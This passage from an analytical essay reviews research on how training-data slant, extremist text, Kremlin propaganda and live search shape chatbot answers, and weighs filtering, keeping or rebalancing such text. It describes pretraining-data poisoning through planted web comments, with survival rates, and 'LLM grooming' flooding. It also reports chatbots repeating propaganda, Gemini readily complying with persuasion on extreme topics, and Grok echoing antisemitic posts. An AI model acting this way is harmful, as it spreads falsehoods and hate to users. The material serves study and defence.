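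C4's blocklist may have contributed to its lean toward supporting LGBTQ rights, because hostile pages are presumably more likely than supportive ones to contain a listed slur.

### What a correlation across eight issues can show

To compare data with answers, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy positions, such as more environmental protection or tighter limits on migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed each position. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

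(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights and protections for minorities, and 641 opposed it. Dividing the difference between these counts by their total gives a stance score of 0.52, on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support).

The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agreed every time scored 1, and one that wavered scored near 0.

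The correlation, *r*, across the eight issues averaged 0.88. It was highest, at 0.963, between Olmo 3's example answers and the version of the model trained on them. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

A high correlation means that a model is most favourable to the policies its data favours most. It does not show whether the model's slant is weaker than, equal to or stronger than the data's. If a corpus scored 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 on three issues and the model scored 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model's stances were twice as strong.

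The correlation also says little about which corpus a model learned from, because the corpora resemble one another so closely. Falcon 2's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, and RefinedWeb's have one of 0.956 with Dolma 3's. When two quantities have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Here that gives 0.70 to 0.98. Falcon 2 would match Dolma 3 fairly well even though its developers never trained it on that corpus. A rival explanation is that almost any large collection of opinions favours clean air over budget cuts, and the models' answers follow those preferences.

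Olmo 3 had the same broad pattern of stances before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining established the pattern. The correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.96 after the model was trained on the example answers, but this may be due to chance, since the comparison covers only eight issues and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

However, Olmo 3 is a poor test of whether a slant survives later training, because its post-training data leaned the same way as its corpus, and more strongly. A better test would use post-training data that is neutral or leans another way. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between the data and the answers as associative, and do not claim that changing the data would change the answers in proportion.

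Experiments that change the training data avoid much of this difficulty. In the GPT-2 experiment, researchers trained two identical copies of the model, one on toxic text and the other on harmless text, so no widespread preference can explain why their completions differed. But neither copy then went through post-training. Waight and colleagues came closer to testing whether a slant survives later training. They trained copies of Llama 2 on different Chinese news, then gave each the same question-answering training, and the copies still differed.

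*From Data to Model in Bias* includes a fine-tuning experiment, and Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, studied how the choice of fine-tuning data affects a model's political and economic bias. These experiments show how far later training can shift a model's bias, but not how much of the corpus's slant remains.

### Agreeing with extremism and volunteering it

Recent tests of chatbots usually involve requests or whole conversations, which makes the influence of the corpus harder to isolate. A model can agree with a conspiracy theory it never learned in training, because the user has just explained it. If the model brings up the theory first, the source must be something else, such as the corpus, post-training or live search. Extremist content that the user didn't introduce is therefore better evidence of a slant in the data.

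In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the testers needed no tricks to get round its safeguards. The three companies probably train on much of the same public web, so the difference more likely comes from post-training and safeguards than from the amount of extremist text in each corpus.

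In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) studied how ten chatbots respond to users who already hold or are exploring extremist views. Two analysts played users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, ranging from the curious to those who wanted to act. They collected 1,800 responses and rated the risk of each from 1 to 5.

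Arya, a chatbot from the far-right-friendly platform Gab, gave high-risk answers in 162 of its 180 responses. The nine mainstream chatbots did so in about one in 30 responses, or roughly 54 in all. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than the user's prompts. Their test cannot show which part of Arya's design produced these answers, since a standing instruction to the model could have much the same effect as training on extremist text.

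Most of the higher-risk answers reinforced harmful narratives, especially conspiracy theories, instead of directly inciting violence. The average risk score of mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 during a conversation. A model's corpus doesn't change during a conversation, so the conversation itself seems to cause the rise. The analysts may have contributed to it, because they pressed harder when a chatbot began to validate harmful views.

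Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, were riskier than general-purpose ones in this test. Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The researchers configured the companions to be "edgy", loyal and non-judgemental, which could make them more likely to agree with whatever the user believes.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has built a benchmark called Elevate and tested 11 chatbots on it. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that a simulated user sends messages based on research into real extremism, and that human experts check the scenarios and the scoring. The simulated user wants information in some scenarios and has a grievance in others.

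Elevate's basic rule is that a model should never "endorse or independently introduce" ideologically motivated material of this kind, as Mackenzie Rice explains in the interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges decide it did. Rice defends majority voting by arguing that experts disagree about where harm begins when a user is only exploring an idea.

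Treating both behaviours as failures makes sense for protecting users, but studying the corpus requires counting them separately. The information-seeking scenarios are more useful for studying the corpus, because a user who only asks a question gives the model less to agree with. Abid's test was better still, since nothing in the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" suggests violence.

### An experiment that would settle the question

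The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus contains the disputed text, then give both the same post-training. The model trained without it would need other documents as a replacement, so that both train on the same amount of text. Researchers have tried partial versions of this test on small models with text from 4chan.

Suppose the disputed text promotes a conspiracy theory, and researchers count how often each model's answers to a neutral question mention the theory. These numbers are invented.

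| | With the text | Without the text | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| After identical post-training | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

Post-training has removed four-fifths of the percentage-point difference between the two models, but it has not changed the ratio, because the first model is still four times as likely to volunteer the theory. Researchers would need to report both measures, along with results from several training runs, since two models can differ by a few points by chance.

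A test of whether a corpus's slant survives later training would need indirect prompts as well as direct questions, because direct questions about Muslims would have missed most of the bias that personal names revealed in InstructGPT. The test should also cover data voids, neglected subjects on which extremists wrote much of the available text.

The post-training data would also need checking, because the language models that wrote the example answers may have learned the same theory from their own corpora. Both models in the experiment could then learn it from those answers, including the one whose corpus never contained it.

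## Whether the source is the training data or live search

Training two models on different corpora would show what each had learned, but many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Much of the dispute over whether training data or live search matters more concerns the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. It described the network's method as LLM grooming, or flooding, which means publishing text in bulk so that models will learn it or find it in a search. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 5 per cent of the answers collected supported such claims and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. It attributed these results to data voids, where reliable text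 is scarce.

### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5

Alyukov's team tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts on 22 April 2025. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and three dealt with claims that many news outlets had debunked. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Armenia.

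Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. But ten of their own 13 prompts were obscure, so the choice of prompts explains less of the gap than one might expect. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard and produced 160 of the audit's 416 answers. Only 21 of the 416 supported a false claim, so even if all 21 came from NewsGuard's prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13 per cent. The NewsGuard prompts they left out may have been harder, but NewsGuard did not publish its full set.

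Scoring accounts for some of the difference. According to Alyukov's team, NewsGuard did not distinguish answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In the team's own audit, 34 answers referred to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a claim. Counting the other 30 as failures would raise the total to at most 51 of 416, or 12 per cent. Some of those 30 still deserve criticism, because a third presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports" and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

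The average also depends on which chatbots are tested. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while the other three chatbots together gave about 7 such answers out of 312, or 2 per cent. An audit of a different set of chatbots could easily have found an average several times higher.

Timing may also have helped. The second audit took place several weeks after NewsGuard's widely covered report, so the companies had had time to respond, and a chatbot that searched for one of the false claims NewsGuard had tested could have found articles debunking it. Without NewsGuard's full prompts and scoring rules, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

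### What a link to a Pravda site shows

A link is good evidence of live search, because a chatbot normally takes its links from search results. All 34 references to Pravda sites appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts, and Copilot gave nearly all of these references. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful flooding would have produced references across all kinds of prompts, so they attribute the pattern to data voids.

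That inference is less certain than the figures behind it. A flooding campaign would do best on neglected topics, where it has the least competition, so it would produce much the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. The two explanations differ mostly over whether the network's publishers intended to reach chatbots. The researchers suggest more reliable reporting on neglected topics, which should help in either case.

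The links also don't explain most of the false answers, since 17 of the 21 answers that supported a claim did not use a Pravda link to do so. Gemini was the chatbot most likely to support a claim, yet it supplied few if any of the links. It may have learned the claims in training, read them on a page it did not cite, or agreed with a prompt that already contained them. The audit did not test the chatbots with search switched off, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

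### What the 2026 audits add

Audits of newer models disagree just as widely. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions that was created by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent refuted them.

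In October the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks false and hostile content online, looked for data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes questions about these topics. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent.

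One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia's defence ministry announced its capture in July 2026, but according to GDI the village was never captured. Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI's 70 per cent figure for answers that repeated a claim includes careful answers like Claude's. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent, or about 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers.

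The Volnoye answers almost certainly came from live search. Mistral's answer was dated August 2026, a few weeks after the announcement, and developers finish a training corpus well before they release a model.

The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found the least propaganda. Greene and Shapiro used a system to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, then put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions drawn from propaganda, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

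| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Not compared here | 33% repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on known Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% supported a claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI | Known data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated a claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
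| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and ordinary news on Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. The choice of questions is a better explanation, because although smaller samples leave more to chance, chance could hardly turn 10 per cent into 70. Their audit better reflects what people asking about the war usually see, while GDI's shows what can happen when they ask about a topic that only Kremlin-aligned sites cover.

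The best model also depends on the measure. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them. A chatbot can therefore avoid citing Kremlin domains and still repeat a false claim, as Gemini did in 2025.

Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This finding concerns access to the content and does not establish how often chatbots endorse it.

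### How much planted text survives into a corpus

Flooding works through pretraining only if the text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text placed in the public comment sections of other people's websites would be lost. They simulated this on saved Common Crawl pages, using the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, and posted nothing on live sites.

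| Step | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Crawled pages on which the researchers detected comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comments that survive text extraction | 71.9% |
| Pages that then survive the filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives the overall share:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent of crawled pages.

About 4 per cent of the pages that carried a planted comment would reach the corpus with the comment intact. The filters did little to single out the planted text, since only 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments passed.

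Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the pages crawled and the second a share of the documents left after filtering. More importantly, reaching 0.13 per cent would require a successful comment on every page where the researchers detected a comment section. Some sites require an account and moderators delete spam, so a real campaign would succeed on far fewer pages.

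The researchers also tested whether such text affects a model. They pretrained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text in which 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the tokens came from writing that favoured one company over a rival. The models then clearly leaned towards that company.

Post-training on clean examples removed much of that lean, and more of it from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent. The biggest commercial models are many times larger and might keep even less, but extending the trend that far is a guess. The test covered well-known companies such as Boeing and Airbus, and planted text might last longer on a subject that few other people have written about.

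Training is therefore a possible route for propaganda, but it is slower than live search and loses most of the text along the way.

### What fetched state media does to an answer

Auditors observe chatbots from outside, so they cannot control which pages a chatbot reads. Li and colleagues, who counted state media in web corpora, also ran an experiment in which they chose the pages. A model had to answer 720 questions about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked about Crimea, for example, in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

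Four models answered under three conditions: without any fetched text, with Wikipedia articles, and with state media articles. Each model stayed the same across the conditions, so any consistent change in its answers came from the articles.

Wikipedia articles brought the English answers closer to the reference answers in seven of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. State media articles moved them further away in eight of 16 comparisons and closer in only two. Wikipedia articles had an advantage in this test because the reference answers also came from Wikipedia. The results do show that fetched state media can pull a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

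Li and colleagues also varied the mix of state media. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian ones. This widened the gap between languages, especially when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. With those articles, Llama 3.1 and Command-R matched the reference answer more than twice as often in the language of the country that controls the territory as in the other claimants' languages. When they pooled articles from all the claimants, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with the reference.

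The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. A search engine returns state media alongside newspapers, encyclopedias and blogs, but these models received only state media. All four models also date from 2024. The experiment may be fairly realistic, though, for questions in languages with few other publishers.

### From Stormfront to an encyclopedia to a chatbot

Extremist text can also reach a chatbot through another site that looks respectable. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within days. They found 42 citations of the white supremacist site Stormfront, which English Wikipedia did not cite, and 107 of the anti-immigration site VDARE.

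The 12,522 citations of sites with very low credibility scores made up 0.03 per cent of Grokipedia's total. That implies about 42 million citations, of which roughly one in a million were to Stormfront. But the weak sources are concentrated in articles on sensitive topics, and 21.7 per cent of articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted.

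Triedman and Mantzarlis also found about 1,000 citations of conversations with the Grok chatbot. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok supplied some and described it as partly speculative. A claim from the conversation then appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with a link to the chat as its source.

Other companies' chatbots soon began to use Grokipedia. The Guardian tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, in January 2026. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions, according to 80.lv. Claude also cited it on subjects such as petroleum production, Digitec reports.

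One of the Guardian's questions was about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian of the Third Reich who gave expert evidence against the Holocaust denier David Irving in Irving's libel trial. Evans had already tested Grokipedia at the Guardian's request. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that he found falsehoods in the entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister. Speer had spread them about himself, and a later book had corrected them. Evans complained that the site gave chatroom comments the same standing as serious scholarship.

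ChatGPT took biographical details about Evans from Grokipedia, and Digitec reports that some of them were demonstrably false. Live search is by far the most likely route, since GPT-5.2 came out only about two months after Grokipedia. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT did not always list Grokipedia as a source, so readers may not have been able to trace the errors.

Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT searches a broad range of sources and filters out links associated with "high-severity harms". A false detail in a historian's biography would be unlikely to trigger such a filter. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about media bias against Donald Trump. The errors appeared on a more obscure subject, as the data-void explanation would predict.

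Nobody has traced a particular claim from Stormfront through Grokipedia to a chatbot's answer. There is separate evidence for each step, and the false details about Evans may be unrelated to extremist sites.

Grokipedia is also a minor source overall. Using data from the search-marketing company Ahrefs, Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026) counts 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. But Wikipedia had 1,615 times as many visits from search engines, so relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Grokipedia may have become less prominent since its peak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* describes a later fall in Google's results, with signs of the same in ChatGPT.

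Many Grokipedia articles contain little that Wikipedia does not. Of those Triedman and Mantzarlis collected, 56 per cent carried a notice saying that the text came from Wikipedia, and these were nearly identical to the originals in meaning. Rewriting was more common in a study of almost 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited topics, for which Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports a rewritten share of 66 per cent. Grokipedia's news sources had a similar political leaning to Wikipedia's overall, but leaned further right in articles on religion, history, literature and art.

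A chatbot that cites Grokipedia on a power station will therefore probably give much the same answer as one that cites Wikipedia. The risk is greater for history and biography, where Evans found errors. The risk also persists in newer versions of the site. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026 and found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content and publications by think tanks and campaign groups.

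### When instructions and users' posts are the cause

Some extremist answers draw little on propaganda sites or encyclopedias. In July 2025 Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X, posted a series of antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Grok also described itself as "Mecha Hitler" (Çelebi, 2026).

xAI apologised on X a few days later and said the underlying language model was not at fault. It blamed an update to the surrounding code, which had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok echo users' posts even when those contained extremist views.

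The timing supports the company's account, although a coding error is less embarrassing for it than a flawed model. A corpus does not change overnight, so a sudden change in behaviour that ends when the developer removes some instructions suggests that those instructions caused it. The corpus still played a part, because a model has to have learned antisemitic tropes before the instructions and the posts can prompt it to elaborate on them.

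### Tests that separate the routes

The most direct test is to ask one model the same question many times with search switched off and many times with it on.

| Claim appears with search off | Claim appears with search on | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Training, possibly reinforced by fetched pages |
| No | Yes | Fetched pages |
| Yes | No | Training, with fetched pages correcting it |

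The question should not contain the claim, or the model may agree with it to please the user. The standing instructions also have to stay the same, or a case like Grok's could be mistaken for an effect of search. Each question should be asked several times because answers vary. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's verdict on a claim differed in 17 per cent of comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

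Dates offer a simpler check. If a claim first appeared after the developer finished collecting training data, the model must have got it from a search or from the user. Older claims are harder to trace because they could also have come from the training data.

Researchers can find evidence that a claim came from the training data by turning search off and asking the model to complete a distinctive passage, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news. If the training corpus is open, they can also look for the claim there.

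To test whether an answer came from live search, researchers need a record of every page the chatbot read. Citations are an incomplete record, since GDI found that Claude searched in two ways and only one produced citations. With a full record, researchers can remove or replace those pages and ask again, as Li and colleagues did. A drop in citations alone proves little, because when GDI excluded 191 listed sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost vanished from the results but the number of answers that agreed with the claims did not clearly change.

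Any such result applies only to the model tested, because pages that a model now finds through search can be included in later training data. ChatGPT's errors about Evans's biography in January 2026 seem to have depended on live search. A model trained on a later crawl that includes Grokipedia could make the same errors with search switched off.

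## What removing, keeping or rebalancing text achieves

A developer who does not want a model to repeat claims from Stormfront or a state news agency can delete text from those sources before training. The developer can also keep the text and rely on post-training, exclude only certain publishers and topics, or add material to the corpus, such as more text in small languages or explanations alongside hostile passages.

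Developers' reports offer little help in choosing between removing, keeping and rebalancing text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the model's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the corpus and plan to look for more specific harms. Its account of the filtering doesn't mention extremist text or give any measure of the filtering's effect.

### What toxicity filters cost

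Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on altered versions of two open corpora, C4 and the Pile. In one set of experiments, they removed every document that the toxicity classifier Perspective scored above a cut-off. Models trained with stricter filters wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text, a skill needed for forum moderation, and at answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

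| Share of C4 kept after the toxicity filter | Change in average question-answering score |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | +0.2 |
| 95% | −0.7 |
| 86% | −1.2 |
| 76% | −2.0 |
| 61% | −2.7 |

Having less text to learn from may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it, because two other ways of removing text raised the average score. A quality filter that kept 73 per cent of C4 raised it by 1.2, and dropping the *least* toxic 8 per cent of documents raised it by 1.7.

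The books in the Pile contain more profanity and sex than its other sources, but they are also long and well edited. Training without them made the models' output less toxic but also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7. A toxicity filter cannot easily separate a novel that contains swearing from abuse, so it removes some of both.

Filtering may also become harder to justify as computing gets cheaper. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions, including one that kept only English pages, even though the test was to predict English text.

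None of the five filters targeted hostility, and the test measured how well the models predicted text, not what they wrote. The result is also far from current practice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text might outperform filtered text on a full-sized crawl at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a million times the computing used to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

### How long the effect of removal lasts

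A filter that improves a freshly pretrained model may make little difference after further training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for safety, then pretrained one model on all of it and another only on the text rated safest. They then gave both models the same training in refusing harmful requests, followed by training on maths problems unrelated to safety.

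The model trained on all the text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with 43.8 per cent. Maini and colleagues think the second model had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap between two training runs could be chance, but these results don't show that removing the unsafe text helped.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for a narrow scientific subject. They removed documents on potentially dangerous biology and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. When they then tried to teach the models the subject, the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities.

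O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the developer is trying to remove. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model trained without them cannot easily reconstruct it. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on particular facts. To check this, they tested two of Maini's models. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered one, and much easier to steer into it with a few examples in the prompt.

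In extremist text, contempt for a group is a tendency, while the names, dates and invented statistics of an obscure conspiracy theory are closer to knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, deletion should have its most lasting effect on data voids, topics on which extremists wrote most of what a model could learn, and much less effect on hostility in general. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested extremist text separately. Even where deletion works, live search can undo it by putting the deleted information into the prompt. The filtered models could still use biology texts that the researchers supplied that way.

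Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents might reduce the loss of useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026) took this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A classifier marked the unwanted tokens, and the training program either skipped them when it adjusted the model or replaced them with a placeholder. On the Kisumu library's local history page, this would hide the slur in the colonial court record and keep everything else.

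Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of training data and measured how much ability in biology the models lost with it. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering was also far more thorough in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, that model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

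Their models could also still learn to refuse medical questions, and did so better than a model trained on all the text. This is evidence against the idea that a model must be trained on bad material to reject it, at least where that material is knowledge. The result might differ for hostile text. The method also depends on the classifier. If the classifier over-flags identity terms, as several systems did in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the method would keep a page about lesbians but hide the word "lesbian" in it.

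### Keeping hostile text: the 4chan experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping some toxic text in the training data. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of C4, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five. They trained each version twice.

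Li and colleagues next applied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it writes. As a model processes text, each of its small components called attention heads produces a list of numbers. The researchers gave the model sentences that people had labelled as toxic or harmless and found, for each head, the direction in which the numbers for the two kinds of sentence differed. They picked the 30 heads that separated the sentences best. As the model wrote, they pushed the numbers in those heads away from the toxic side.

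The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected from the web. The last column gives the average penalty for predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
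| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic when it was not steered. After steering, however, the model trained on those posts was less toxic than the C4 model. Toxicity in the steered models was lowest at a 4chan share of about 10 per cent. It rose again above that share but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

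The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so a rare concept shares a direction with unrelated ones. Steering such a model away from toxicity also disturbs the concepts that share toxicity's direction. More examples give a concept a clearer direction of its own, as Li and colleagues found for a rare pattern in a tiny artificial network. The evidence from the real models is weaker. Simple classifiers using the attention heads' activations distinguished toxic from harmless sentences about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text, although the gain was more visible among the best heads, which are the ones used for steering.

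Strong steering makes the model worse at predicting text. When the penalty rises from 2.62 to 3.23, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by almost half. A fair comparison therefore needs two models with similar penalties. Medium steering with 4chan text has a slightly lower penalty than strong steering without it (2.85 against 2.88). The 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen, which covers statements about minorities (8.2 against 19.8). It is slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so the benefit does not extend to every kind of prompt.

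Most commercial developers rely more on post-training than on steering, and the results of post-training also vary. When Li and colleagues trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 10 per cent 4chan text in its pretraining data scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the one without it scored 38.9. Training on example answers alone produced nearly equal scores of 37.6 and 39.3, respectively.

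Li and colleagues warn that the best share for their small models may not suit others. The larger problem is that their lowest share above zero was 5 per cent, a hundred times the share of extremist or hateful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what a developer should do about 0.05 per cent. The "clean" models were not entirely clean either, since C4 includes pages from Stormfront. Training a model with the same amount of harmless forum chat would help check that the hostility, and not just the extra conversation, made the difference.

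Rudeness is also a poor measure of extremism. Posts on that 4chan board express plenty of extremist ideas, but Perspective, which scored the models' output, mostly measures tone. The essay in Dolma that began with Michelle Obama's trip to South Africa would probably have scored low on Perspective. ToxiGen includes some politely worded hostility, so steering may have reduced that too. But a model could stop insulting people and still make the same argument about them, and its scores would improve.

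### Excluding propaganda by publisher and topic

State propaganda is seldom rude, so developers who want to exclude it have to filter by publisher or topic. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) used both criteria to filter Russian state propaganda from their model's training data. The model, built by the Latvian company Tilde, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. As far as they know, nobody had filtered a training corpus for Russian state propaganda in this way before.

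They first applied blocklists of web domains to every language. The lists included outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

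The second step removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. If these were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text in the corpus.

Bergmanis and colleagues cite Russian law to justify the special treatment of Russian. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and the state has also widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda". Russian text on these subjects is therefore one-sided, whatever Russians think. Waight and colleagues reason similarly about China.

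Filtering out propaganda lets the developer decide which politics counts as propaganda. This is less of a concern for the domain lists, because public bodies drew up the sanctions behind them and publishers can challenge those sanctions in court. RT France did so in 2022 and lost before the EU's General Court. Bergmanis and colleagues consider compliance a legal obligation, although the sanctions they cite ban broadcasting and distribution and do not obviously extend to training a model.

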